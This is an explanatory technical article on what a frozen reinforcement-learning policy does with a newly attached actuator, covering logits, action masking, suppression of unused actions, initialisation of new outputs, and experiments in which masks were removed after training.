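# What a frozen reinforcement-learning policy does with actuators it was never trained to use

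## What does it mean to attach a new actuator to a frozen policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves at a task by trial and error. The agent repeatedly receives information about its surroundings and takes an action. From time to time it also receives a number that scores how well things are going. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the subject, calls the information an observation, the number a reward, and the rule that turns observations into actions a policy. Today the policy is usually a neural network, a very large formula whose adjustable coefficients, called weights, determine which action it produces for each observation.

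Our example is an invented warehouse cart with a camera and drive software that accepts four commands, which make up its action set: forward, back, turn left and turn right. The cart earns a point of reward when it reaches the shelf named in its current order and loses one when it hits something. It resembles the simulated robots in the Multi-Robot Warehouse, one of the test environments in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020). Each of those robots can turn left, turn right, move forward, or load and unload a shelf, and it earns a reward of 1 for delivering a requested shelf. Our cart has no loading action.

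During training, the cart makes thousands of trips, and after each batch the learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to reward more probable. The aim is a policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The policy is frozen once the engineers stop training and install the network with its weights fixed.

Freezing a policy fixes only its weights. Its commands still change as the camera image changes, and some networks also carry a memory that they update at every step. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a frozen walking controller with such a memory in a simulated humanoid robot in *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*. The controller completed 19 of 21 test walks with its memory intact. When they erased the memory before every step, the controller completed none with the same weights,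 and every run ended within 1.3 seconds.

Now suppose the warehouse bolts a gripper to the front of the cart a year later. An actuator is anything through which the policy's output changes the world, such as a motor, a valve or a software command, so the gripper is a new actuator. The cart may ignore the gripper, send it arbitrary commands, or lose some of its driving skill. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020) point out in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* that engineers naturally add control components to a robot over its lifetime. But reinforcement-learning theory mostly doesn't cover such additions, because its standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, has a fixed set of actions.

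### How a network's output becomes a command

The network does its work in layers, and the last layer has one output for each action. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, write the arrangement as a short formula:

z_a(s) = φ(s) · w_a

Here φ(s) is the list of numbers, called features, that the earlier layers compute from situation s, and all the actions share it. Each action a also has its own list of weights, w_a. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives z_a, the action's raw score, or logit. If the cart's network computes 64 features, its last layer holds four lists of 64 weights, one each for forward, back, left and right. Bolting a gripper onto the cart does not add a fifth list, so nothing in the network corresponds to the gripper. Chandak and colleagues note more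 generally that the number of weights often depends on the number of actions, so it is unclear how to adapt the policy when the number of actions grows.

Logits can be any number, so a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Suppose the aisle ahead is clear and the logits are 2 for forward, 1 for left, and 0 for right and back. The powers are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11, so the probabilities are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%.

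The control software can use these figures in two ways. Under greedy execution, it always takes the action with the highest score, so the cart drives forward. Under sampled execution, it draws an action at random according to the probabilities, so the cart reverses in an empty aisle about once in twelve decisions. Engineers normally use sampling during training because trial and error needs variety, but they may use either method afterward. The choice matters a lot for a new actuator because an action with a small probability never happens under greedy execution but will eventually happen under sampling.

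On many robots, the policy network sends every motor its own number at every step instead of picking one action from a list. Sampling then means adding random noise to each number, and the counterpart of greedy execution is to leave the noise out. Such a robot sends a gripper command alongside the driving commands, without having to choose between them.

### Five ways to wire the gripper

The policy can't ignore or misuse the gripper until someone writes the code that sends a number to the gripper's motor. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes two places where people decide how to make such a connection: the layout of the network's output, which defines what the policy can command, and an execution layer underneath, which translates the output into movements of a particular body. There are five ways to connect the cart's gripper, and "the policy's response to the gripper"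 means something different under each.

The engineers can leave the gripper on a default command such as "stay open". Guan and colleagues' humanoid works this way. It has 29 powered joints. The policy controls the 15 in the legs and waist, while the 14 arm joints receive fixed targets that hold them in place. The policy still receives the position and speed of all 29 joints as input, including the arms it cannot move. A second program can also supply the commands instead of a constant. *Sumo* (2026) reports that this worked when targets from a separate planning program replaced the arm commands of a ready-made walking policy for the same type of humanoid. In both cases the policy has no response to the new actuator, and whoever picked the constant or wrote the planner decided what the actuator does. Chandak and colleagues call ignoring new actions the "trivial solution" and fault it for giving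 up any reward the new actions could have earned.

Even a motionless gripper can affect how the cart drives. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes robot control as a loop in which each action influences the next observation. A gripper that blocks part of the camera's view, or whose weight makes the cart harder to turn, affects this loop even if it receives no commands.

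Another option is to connect the gripper to an existing output, for example so that it closes whenever the network outputs "back". The policy is then still responding to a driving problem, and whoever wrote the mapping decided what that response does to the gripper. *DexFormer 2.0* (2026), the closest case to the cart's in the recent literature, shows how much the result depends on the mapping. It describes a policy that was trained by reinforcement learning to grasp objects with 18 combinations of robot arm and many-fingered hand, then frozen and run on simple two-jaw grippers it had never trained with. Wiring the thumb and index-finger outputs straight to the jaws almost never produced a stable grasp. With the same network, sending the outputs through a virtual hand, which software translated into jaw movements, produced one in 7.55% to 16.62% of attempts. The network managed 89% on the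 combinations from its training. The comparison with the cart is imperfect because the grippers replaced a hand, whereas the cart gains something extra, and because the policy was trained on many bodies so that it would transfer.

Reused outputs work better when their numbers mean the same thing on the new robot. *Physical AI* cites UMI, a system whose policy outputs the path the gripper should follow, while each robot works out its own joint movements. Developers moved such a policy from a fixed arm to a four-legged robot with no further training. By contrast, the models in *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), which learned from recorded robot demonstrations, output seven numbers for the position, rotation and opening of a robot's gripper, but each robot reads these in its own coordinate frame and as either positions or speeds, so the same numbers can produce very different motions on different machines.

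The cart's makers may also have left a spare output in the network. Spare outputs are common in robotics. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), another survey, lists three usual ways to control robots with different motors using one model, and two of them use a fixed-width output that most robots only partly fill. The model in *One Policy, Many Embodiments* (2026) has 80 output slots, ten of them reserved for a wheeled base. On a robot without one, the software excludes those ten slots from training and never passes them to the controller.

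An output is masked when a rule outside the network keeps it from having any effect. If the policy picks from a list of actions, the usual method is to replace the action's logit with a huge negative number just before the softmax. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions, each with a logit of 1 and so a probability of 25%. Masking one action raises the other three to 33% each and leaves the masked one with practically zero. Training also applies zero correction to the masked logit. Software that steers a frozen policy from outside may be unable to undo the mask. The method in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) multiplies the policy's probabilities by a second set of preferences, so an action with zero probability stays at zero.

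Unlike a masked output, an inert output is one the policy could select during training, but selecting it had no effect. The Atari games that researchers use as a test bed have many such outputs. The full joystick has 18 positions, but *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) gives the example of Phoenix, where down-left, left and up-left all have the same effect as left, and where the software offers only eight positions by default. A cart whose software had always accepted "close gripper" and discarded it would also have an inert output.

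If someone lifts the mask or connects the unused output to a gripper, the gripper receives whatever value the policy produces there, which training never tested on a gripper. The person who makes the connection shares responsibility for that choice with the designer who left the spare output. However, a slot that is masked on one robot may still have been trained on another. The ten wheeled-base slots are masked for a fixed arm, for example, but the same model may have learned to use them from robots with wheels.

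Since the policy has no spare output, the engineers can add one by giving the last layer a fifth list of 64 weights, which need starting values. *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (2025) does this whenever the action set grows, keeping the old outputs' weights fixed and starting the new ones at random. If the cart's new output gives "close gripper" a logit of 0 in the clear aisle, the softmax total rises from 12.11 to 13.11 and the action gets a probability of 7.6%. A greedy cart never closes the gripper there, but a sampling cart closes it about once in thirteen decisions. The sampling cart's chance of driving forward also drops from 61% to 56%, even though the driving weights haven't changed. If the new logit is 3, "close gripper" gets 62%, and a greedy cart closes the gripper at every step instead of driving forward.

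So the policy's response here is an accident of the starting weights, and whoever chose those weights determined it, perhaps without realizing. The weights need not be random. In *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) added outputs to a language model for actions such as switching to a calculator. They copied each new output's weights from the word that describes the action, so that the action started out as probable as the word. They still warn that a model with no experience of calculators may give the action a low probability when a calculation calls for it. Both methods then train the enlarged network, whereas the frozen cart's policy gets no further training.

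The remaining option, which has to be in place before training starts, is a policy that takes a list of actions with descriptions as part of its input and scores each one. *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (Jain, Szot and Lim, 2020) presents such a policy, in which a separate network produces the descriptions by summarizing recordings of what each action does. A scoring function combines each description with the current situation, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The number of actions can change from one run to the next without any change to the weights. Only with this design does the policy respond to the gripper itself, because it computes its response from information about what a gripper does. That response depends on the choices of the people who supplied the description and of those who trained the policy on varied lists.

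*NFQ2.0* (2025) uses a simpler, related design in a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. Its network takes the motor command as an input, so the developers could let a network trained with three commands choose among 33. It balanced the pole better than before, without any further training. But the added commands were only different strengths of push from the same motor. A policy trained only to score pushes would have had no basis for scoring a gripper's commands.

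## What does a network output do if it was never trained?

The number that an untrained output sends to the gripper depends on what happened to that output while the rest of the network learned to drive. The cart's makers may have offered "close gripper" as an action before the cart had a gripper, blocked it with a mask, given it a separate output connected to nothing, or added it after training ended. These cases produce different values, which can be estimated from the softmax formula and the rule that adjusts the weights.

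### How training moves a logit

Many policies learn by the policy gradient method. After a batch of trips, the algorithm estimates an advantage for every action the cart took. The advantage is how much more reward followed the action than the policy collects on average from the same situation. A positive advantage raises that action's logit and lowers the others, and a negative advantage does the opposite. In Huang and Ontañón's example, an agent has four equally likely actions. If it takes the first one and earns a reward of 1, the algorithm changes the four logits by +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, multiplied by a small step size.

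Zabounidis and colleagues average over all the actions the policy might have taken. The expected change in the logit of action a in situation s is then proportional to

π(a|s) · A(s,a)

where π(a|s) is the action's probability and A(s,a) is its advantage. An action that the policy never takes gets no push, and neither does an action that is exactly as good as the policy's average. The changes to all the logits also add up to zero, as they do in the example.

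### An action that was available but useless

If the cart's software accepted "close gripper" from the start but discarded it, the cart would waste a decision each time it chose that command. Once the cart drives reasonably well, wasting a decision is worse than average, so the command's advantage is negative and training lowers its logit.

Lowering the "close gripper" logit in the aisles where the cart trained also affects places the cart has never been, because the last layer uses the same weights for that action in every situation. Zabounidis and colleagues call the result valid action suppression. In their example, an agent walks down a corridor that ends in a staircase. The action "descend" does nothing in the corridor, so training makes it less likely there, and by the time the agent reaches the stairs it almost never tries the one action that would help.

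Their Theorem 1 puts a limit on the probability that is left. It concerns an action a that was useless in every situation visited so far, and an unvisited situation s* in which a would be useful. All n actions start with the same probability, 1/n, and two conditions must hold throughout training:

- **Dominance gap.** In every visited situation, the expected future reward of the useless action is lower than that of the best useful action by some margin.
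- **Feature alignment.** The features the network computes at s* overlap with those it computed in the visited situations. In symbols, φ(s*) · E[c(s) φ(s)] > 0, where c(s) = π(a|s) |A(s,a)| is the size of the push in situation s and E is the average over visited situations.

Each update then lowers the action's logit at s* by κ = η φ(s*) · E[c(s) φ(s)], where η is the step size. Adding up κ over T updates gives K_T, and the theorem is

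π_T(a|s*) ≤ e^(−K_T) / n

After T updates, the logit at s* has fallen by K_T. The changes to all n logits sum to zero, so the sum of their exponentials is at least n, and the softmax probability is at most e^(−K_T)/n. With the cart's four driving actions plus "close gripper", n is 5, so a K_T of 5 gives a probability of at most 0.13%.

The dominance gap is a weaker condition than the proof needs, because an inequality in the supporting lemma is reversed. A logit falls when its action is worse than the policy's current average, and an action can be much worse than the best one without being below average. Suppose an untrained cart is in a narrow aisle where forward is worth 1, the other three driving commands are worth −1 because they hit a shelf, and "close gripper" is worth 0. If all five are equally likely, the average is −0.4, so the useless action has an advantage of +0.4 and its logit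 rises. The logit starts to fall only when the cart drives well enough that doing nothing is worse than its average. A policy whose training stopped early, or one trained where standing still was often a good choice, may end up with a raised logit for the useless action.

The probability decays exponentially in K_T, not in the number of training steps as Zabounidis and colleagues describe it. Each addition to K_T is proportional to the remaining probability, so the additions shrink as the action becomes rare. If the advantage stays constant, K_T grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of updates, and the probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to that number.

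The fall is still large in practice. Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents on Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions in which a useless action does nothing and earns no reward, like the cart's discarded gripper command. Where the agent could have descended a staircase, the probability of "descend" dropped from about 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames. In a dungeon game, the probability of opening a door dropped from about 9% to below 0.1%. The Craftax agent recovered only after it reached staircases often enough to relearn the action, which took more than 100 million frames. A frozen policy can't recover this way, because it keeps whatever probability it had when training stopped.

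The theorem fits the cart well, with s* being any aisle after the gripper arrives. If the camera can't see the gripper, the features are the same as in training and the suppression applies in full. The proof treats the features as fixed, whereas training changes them, but the experiments used ordinary deep networks.

Language models show a similar pattern. Their outputs correspond to tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and some tokens hardly ever occur in the training text. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that training moves the output weights of these tokens in a shared direction, so the model reliably gives them very negative logits. They tested suspicious tokens in a range of models with repetitive prompts that give an ordinary token a high probability. The tokens that stayed below 1% probability typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a model's whole vocabulary.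 The test can't fully separate a suppressed output from a poorly trained input, since these tokens were also rare as inputs during training.

Many algorithms also reward entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability, with a bonus scaled by a coefficient β. The bonus pushes the logit of a suppressed action back up. Zabounidis and colleagues derive a floor on the action's probability of exp(−r_max / (β(1−γ))), where r_max is the largest reward per step and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. With β = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, the floor is e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero.

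Their update formula gives a more useful estimate. When the pushes from reward and entropy cancel out for every action, the probability of one action relative to another is e^(−gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their advantages. If a wasted decision reduces the cart's return by 0.05 and β is 0.01, "close gripper" is 0.7% as likely as the best action. If it reduces the return by only 0.01, "close gripper" is 37% as likely. Many training programs, including Huang and Ontañón's, rescale the advantages before using them, and the gap must then be in the rescaled units. A policy that samples its actions can therefore still often choose one that never did any good, provided that the action reduced the return only slightly.

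### An action behind a mask

When Huang and Ontañón mask the third of their four actions, the changes to the logits become +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The third change is zero because it is proportional to the masked action's probability, which masking reduces to zero. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), which trains a policy to assign jobs to factory machines, points out that training therefore penalizes permitted actions that turn out badly more than it penalizes forbidden ones. If the cart's makers masked "close gripper" throughout training, the weights for that action are still at their starting values, while training may have lowered the logit for "back" to −3. If someone then removes the mask, the policy can easily rank closing the gripper above reversing.

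The masked logit still drifts, because it is the product of its weights and the shared features, which keep changing as the cart learns to drive. For example, suppose a network has only two features, and a masked action has weights 0.2 and −0.1. If both features start at 1 in some aisle, the logit is 0.1. If training raises them to 10 and 2, the logit becomes 1.8, though training never targeted that action. An output masked throughout training is in nearly the same condition as one added after training.

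An output behaves differently if it was masked only in some situations. Zabounidis and colleagues trained a Craftax agent with a mask that allowed "descend" only on staircases. The action did well there, so its logit rose, and shared features made it rise in places without stairs too. Without the mask, the probability of "descend" in those places would have been around 30% to 50%. The mask hid this effect, which is the opposite of suppression. Huang and Ontañón found that agents perform worse when the mask is removed after training, which the next section covers.

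A designer can avoid the problem by training the masked logits. The job-scheduling paper does this with a penalty proportional to the total probability the network gives to forbidden actions, which pushes their logits down. These outputs end up much like those for actions that were available during training but useless.

### An output that never competed with the others

So far, "close gripper" has shared a softmax with the driving commands, so choosing it meant not driving. The designers could also have given the gripper its own softmax over "open" and "close". The cart would then draw one gripper command and one driving command at every step. Huang and Ontañón's agent for a strategy game works this way. Its action has eight components, each drawn from its own set of logits. They include the type of order (such as move, harvest or attack), a direction for moving and a direction for harvesting.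 When the order is "move", the game ignores the harvesting direction.

When the environment ignores the gripper command during training, "open" and "close" lead to the same reward apart from luck, so neither has an advantage on average. Lucky trips still reinforce the gripper commands that accompanied them, and unlucky trips discourage them, but these updates average out to zero, and the entropy bonus pulls the two probabilities back towards 50% each. If someone then connects a real gripper and the cart samples its actions, the gripper opens or closes more or less at random at every step.

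Without the bonus, chance changes to the policy can add up. Corrections shrink as one option approaches certainty, so if chance moves the policy most of the way to "always close", it tends to stay there. Greedy execution also turns a small accidental difference in probability into consistent behavior. If "close" has 51% and "open" 49%, a greedy cart closes the gripper every time. In another aisle, "open" may happen to be more likely, and the cart would then open the gripper every time.

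### An output added after training

An added output's behavior depends on the other actions' logits as well as its own starting weights. Suppose the trained cart strongly favors driving forward in a clear aisle, with logits of 6 for forward, 2 for left, 1 for right and 0 for back. The engineers add "close gripper" with weights of zero, which gives it a logit of 0 in every situation. Raising e to each of the five logits gives 403.4, 7.4, 2.7, 1 and 1, which add up to 415.5, so the new action has a probability of about 0.24%.

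Under greedy execution, the cart never closes the gripper, because 6 is greater than 0. Under sampling, the chance that it goes 1,000 steps without closing the gripper is 0.9976 to the power of 1,000, or about 9%, so it has about a 91% chance of closing the gripper at least once. At ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds. A tester who watched the cart for only ten seconds would most likely conclude that it ignores the gripper.

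Whether a logit of 0 is high or low depends on the other logits. Subtracting 10 from each of the four driving logits gives −4, −8, −9 and −10 but leaves the driving probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The cart behaves as before until the engineers add an output for closing the gripper with a logit of 0. The exponentials of the driving logits add up to 0.019, while that of the new action is 1, so the cart closes its gripper about 98% of the time if it samples actions and every time if it picks the most probable one.

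Untrained outputs can override trained ones in language models. *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models* (Hewitt, 2021) adds three words from *The Lord of the Rings* to the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with small random starting weights. When asked to continue a sentence about dogs, the model produced only the new words. Nearly all its trained logits were large negative numbers, so the new logits, which were close to zero, were much higher. A larger GPT-2 did not have this problem. Hewitt's best guess is that the overall level of the logits is an accident of training, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

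Policy-gradient training partly fixes the average level of the logits. Its changes to the logits sum to zero, so weights that sum to zero across the outputs at the start continue to do so, and the driving logits average zero in every situation. The highest driving logit is therefore at least zero, and a new output with zero weights can't exceed it. This holds only for plain gradient steps. Adam, the usual optimizer, scales each weight's step separately, so the sum can drift. Checking the actual logits is safer than assuming they average zero.

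Alternatively, the engineers can choose starting weights that make the level irrelevant. In *An Empirical Comparison of Vocabulary Expansion and Initialization Approaches for Language Models*, Mundra, Kishore and colleagues (2024) prove that if the new output's weights are a weighted average of the old outputs' weights, the greedy choice never changes. The new logit is then the same weighted average of the old logits, so it can't exceed the largest of them. This holds for any features, including those from situations unlike the ones in training.

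Hewitt shows that a new output set to the plain average of all n old outputs increases the softmax total by at most a fraction 1/n. That increase is negligible for a language model with 50,000 outputs, but for a cart with four it allows the new action a probability of up to 20%, so the bound does not protect a policy that samples. In the clear aisle, the average of 6, 2, 1 and 0 is 2.25, which gives "close gripper" a probability of about 2.2%, nine times as high as with zero weights.

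Random starting weights are the hardest case to reason about, and they can favor one command over the others. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) shows that a network's structure can make it assign every input to the same class before any training. Those networks were entirely untrained, whereas the cart's new output uses trained features, but something similar can happen there. If the 64 features are all close to 1 in every aisle, the new logit is close to the sum of its 64 random weights, which is the same in every aisle.

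The result then depends on the size of the weights. With weights that typically differ from zero by 0.1, the sum is typically within about 0.8 of zero, so a greedy cart whose forward logit is 6 ignores the gripper. With weights of typical size 1, the sum is typically around 8 above or below zero, and it exceeds 6 for about 23% of randomly initialized carts. Those carts would close the gripper constantly, and most of the others would never use it.

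### Agents that predict reward

Value-based agents have no separate policy output. Their network predicts the total discounted reward that will follow each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The agent therefore compares a new output directly with the predictions for the trained actions. Whether it chooses the new action depends mainly on whether those predictions are positive or negative.

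Suppose the cart receives a reward of −1 per step, a common way to make an agent hurry, and the discount factor is 0.95. If the cart keeps going indefinitely, its discounted return is −1 − 0.95 − 0.95² − ... = −1/(1 − 0.95) = −20. A well-trained network predicts values near −20 for every driving command, with slightly higher values for the better ones. A new output with weights near zero predicts about 0, so a greedy policy always selects it. Even if trips end after ten steps, the trained predictions are around −8, and the policy still selects the new output.

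If the cart earned one point per step instead, the trained predictions would be near +20 and the untrained output would never be chosen. Whether the same network with the same new weights keeps choosing the gripper or never uses it would therefore depend on a constant in the reward that doesn't change the best way to drive. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, give the general rule that adding a constant b to every reward shifts the true values by b/(1−γ), which has the same effect on learning as starting the network from different predictions.

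Researchers use this effect deliberately. In optimistic initialization, an agent starts out predicting too much reward for untried actions, which leads it to try them. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) applied this to Atari games by lowering every reward by 1 − γ, so that a prediction of zero became optimistic. During training, the agent tries the action, finds that it earns little, and lowers its prediction. A frozen agent makes the same choice but can't learn from it, so a cart with negative predictions would keep closing the gripper at every step.

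Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, point out that neural networks usually start with predictions near zero, which is the lowest possible value when rewards are never negative. In a small regression task, they also found that a little training greatly changed the outputs of networks that began with high ones, even for inputs the networks had not trained on. A spare output that was present during training may therefore have drifted away from zero. The clear prediction of 0 versus −20 applies to an output that the engineers add after training.

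### Outputs that command a motor directly

A gripper motor might accept any position between −1 (fully open) and 1 (fully closed). The policy usually samples each command from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, whose average is the network's output and whose standard deviation is the typical size of the noise. A new output often starts with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts about 32% of its commands outside the allowed range. The software typically cuts these back to the nearest limit, so the gripper is told to open fully on about 16% of steps and to close fully on another 16%. At 50 commands a second, that is about 16 such commands every second.

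Without the noise, the command is a constant 0. Because 0 is the middle of the range, the gripper moves to half-closed and stays there, and a valve with the same mapping would stand half open. Whether a zero output does nothing depends on how the engineers mapped outputs to movements.

The outcome is worse for a motor output that was present in training but connected to nothing. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou et al., 2026) analyzes the common practice of computing entropy before the software limits the command. The entropy bonus then has no effect on the mean, but it pushes the standard deviation up with the same force however large it already is. In a connected motor, reward counteracts this because wild commands spoil the task. Nothing counteracts it in an unconnected one, so the noise keeps growing. At a standard deviation of 3, about 74% of commands are out of range, and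 at 10 about 92% are. If this output were connected to a real gripper, it would slam the gripper back and forth between its limits.

He and colleagues did not test unconnected outputs, but in their simulated walking body with 80 muscles, 89% of the muscle commands were within 5% of a limit. Random noise was only part of the cause. When they removed the noise and kept the average commands, 84% were still that close to a limit. When they centred the averages and kept the noise, 78% were. The muscles in that simulation mattered to the task, so reward may have moved the averages outward. That can't happen to an unconnected motor, but the growth of the noise does carry over.

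He and colleagues also retrained the body using a smooth function to keep commands in range, changing only the entropy bonus between runs. The share of commands near a limit was 71% with the usual bonus, 30% with no bonus, and 19% when they computed the entropy of the command actually sent to the muscle. Computed that way, the bonus pulls the average command inward and stops widening the noise once the commands cover the range. An unconnected gripper motor would still receive random commands, but they would be spread more evenly between open and closed.

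### What a developer needs to know

It is therefore predictable that a policy may ignore the gripper or send it arbitrary commands, and neither behavior requires the policy to have any information about grippers. The facts needed to predict the policy's behavior depend on the output's history.

| History of the output | Facts needed to predict its behaviour |
|---|---|
| Available in training but useless, in the same softmax as the other actions | How much a wasted step cost compared with the entropy coefficient; how good the policy was when training stopped |
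| Masked | Whether the mask applied always or only in some situations; the starting weights; any penalty on masked actions |
| Separate from the other actions and connected to nothing | Whether training used an entropy bonus and, for a motor, whether the bonus was computed before or after limiting the command |
| Added after training | The starting weights; the actual level of the trained logits or predicted rewards |

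In every case the developer also has to know whether the policy acts greedily or samples, how many decisions it will make, and what the actuator does when it receives a zero. Most of these facts are in the training code, not the weights, so someone who receives only the frozen network may be unable to learn them. They can still run the network on recorded camera images and read the new output's value.

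Such readings are reliable only for situations like the recorded ones. The first time the gripper closes on a box, the camera may show something that never appeared in training, which would change the features that produce all these logits. The cart's first gripper command is therefore easier to predict than its hundredth.

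## What happens when actions blocked in training are unblocked afterwards?

Researchers have several times trained a policy with an action mask and then run it without the mask. The policies lost between a sixth of their score and all of it. None of these tests added a new actuator, but an always-masked output is much like one that engineers add later, so the tests are the closest available evidence of what the cart would do with a gripper.

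### A harvesting game without its mask

Huang and Ontañón appear to have run the first such test, in a simple strategy game called µRTS. The agent controls a base and a worker on a square grid. It earns one point when the worker harvests a resource and another when the worker brings it back to the base, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Each action has eight components, the first of which selects the grid square of the unit that should act. Usually only the squares holding the base and the worker are valid, and a mask blocked the rest. The mask also applied to the component that selects a target to attack. The other six components were unmasked, so the agent had to learn which orders and directions made sense.

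The agents trained for 500,000 steps with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, on four map sizes. Each result is the average of four runs with different random seeds. The return is the total reward in an episode.

| Map | Squares to choose from | Return with the mask | Return without it | Invalid squares chosen per episode without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
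| 10 × 10 | 100 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 576 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

Choosing an invalid square only wastes a step. On the largest map the agent wasted about three quarters of its steps this way and gave orders to its own units in the remaining quarter. An agent choosing squares at random would have picked one of its own units on only 0.35% of steps, so the network had clearly learned to prefer squares with its own units. The agent also did far better than agents trained with a penalty for invalid choices instead of a mask, which never averaged more than one point on the three larger maps.

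The agent did worse on large maps mainly because they have more invalid squares. If the two valid squares on the largest map were equally likely, and so were the 574 invalid ones, the number of wasted steps implies that the agent was about 93 times as likely to choose a given valid square as a given invalid one. But there were 287 times as many invalid squares, so the agent still chose one of them on three steps out of four. On the smallest map, the same calculation gives a ratio of only about 10 to 1 between a given valid square and a given invalid one, but there were just 14 invalid squares.

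A cart with one blocked gripper command is in a better position. If each of its two useful actions is 93 times as likely as the blocked one, a policy that samples its actions would close the gripper about once in 190 steps, or every 19 seconds at ten decisions a second. If each is 10 times as likely, it would close the gripper about once in 21 steps, or every two seconds.

### The same game, a different result

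*Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used the same game, maps and rewards but trained agents for a million steps. With the mask removed, its standard agents earned little on the smallest map and nothing on the other three. The original agents had kept more than 40% of their score on every map.

Neither study explains the difference. The longer training may have contributed by giving the blocked logits more time to drift. The studies may also have differed in details of their code. In any case, training had not protected the skill that Huang and Ontañón's agents kept.

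Standard action masking doesn't stop the network from giving blocked actions high probability. Let π(a) be the probability the network would give a permitted action without the mask, and let I be the total for all permitted actions. With the mask on, the agent takes that action with probability π(a)/I. If the network moved probability to the blocked actions and shrank every permitted action's probability by the same factor, π(a)/I would stay the same. Training depends only on this ratio, so it does not push the network to keep I large. The agent could give blocked actions 99% of its unmasked probability and still play perfectly with the mask on.

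Hou and colleagues also tested two alternatives. The first still uses the mask to choose actions but computes the update from the unmasked policy, π(a), so reinforcing a permitted action also makes the blocked ones less likely. These agents kept a return of about 30 after the mask was removed. The second also trains the unmasked policy but corrects for the masked policy having chosen the actions, and it did even better.

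By their theorem, the standard update differs from the first alternative by a push on the blocked outputs, multiplied by the advantage of the action taken. The push is downward when the advantage is positive and upward when it is negative. If the advantage estimates were exact, the two effects would cancel on average in every situation. The method's success therefore depends on how the algorithm estimates advantages and limits its updates, so another program might not reproduce it.

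### Collapse in a survival game

Zabounidis and colleagues found a much larger loss. In Craftax, the survival game with 43 actions, only five to eight are valid at a typical moment, and their mask blocked the rest. Their best masked agent had a return of 45.6 with the true mask and −0.9 without it. The returns of two other network designs fell from 38.3 and 30.4 to the same −0.9. In MiniHack Corridor-5, a dungeon game with 11 actions, the best agents fell from 1.0 to between 0.2 and 0.3.

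Craftax's reward rules help to explain the −0.9. The game gives points for achievements and adds or subtracts 0.1 for each health point gained or lost, while an invalid action has no direct effect on reward. An agent that loses nine health points and achieves nothing therefore gets a return of −0.9. The spread between seeds was 0.0, so this was the typical outcome, not an average of good and bad runs.

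The paper attributes these agents' failure to removing the true mask, but doesn't state whether they then ran with no mask or with guesses from an untrained predictor. The −0.9 is in a column labelled "predicted masks", meaning masks from a network trained to guess which actions are valid, but the agents trained only with the true mask had no such network. Agents trained without any mask had identical scores in both columns, which suggests that an agent without a predictor ran unmasked.

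The agents failed more completely than the other measurements would suggest. Even if "descend" wasted 30% to 50% of steps, as its unmasked probability implies, the agents could still move and gather with the rest, only more slowly. Either other useless actions took most of the remaining steps, or something else, such as a meaningless mask, blocked the useful ones. The result is good evidence that the agents depended on the true mask, but weaker evidence of how a policy behaves with no mask.

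The MiniHack score is also hard to interpret because, by default, the game subtracts 0.01 for each invalid action that doesn't use up a turn. An agent that reached the stairs in every episode but took 70 such actions each time would score 0.3, the same as one that reached them in three episodes out of ten without any penalties.

### Why the results differ

In µRTS, the mask applied to only part of the agent's decision. The agent still learned what to order its worker to do, so its orders made sense whenever it happened to select the worker. In Craftax, the mask applied to the whole decision at every step.

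The two masks also differed in how much the valid choices changed. The base stays where it is and the worker mostly moves between nearby squares, so a network can do fairly well by always preferring the same few squares. In Craftax, an action that is valid in one place can be useless a few steps later. Zabounidis and colleagues found that the network's features in situations where an action was valid and in situations where it was invalid stayed correlated at about 0.8 or higher throughout masked training. The mask already removed the invalid actions, so training did little to make the network distinguish these situations.

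Mistakes are also more harmful in Craftax, where a character that stands around can starve or be killed, while the µRTS worker only loses time. These differences make the gap between the two studies less surprising, but they can't fully explain it, because the agents that Hou and colleagues trained also collapsed on three of the four µRTS maps.

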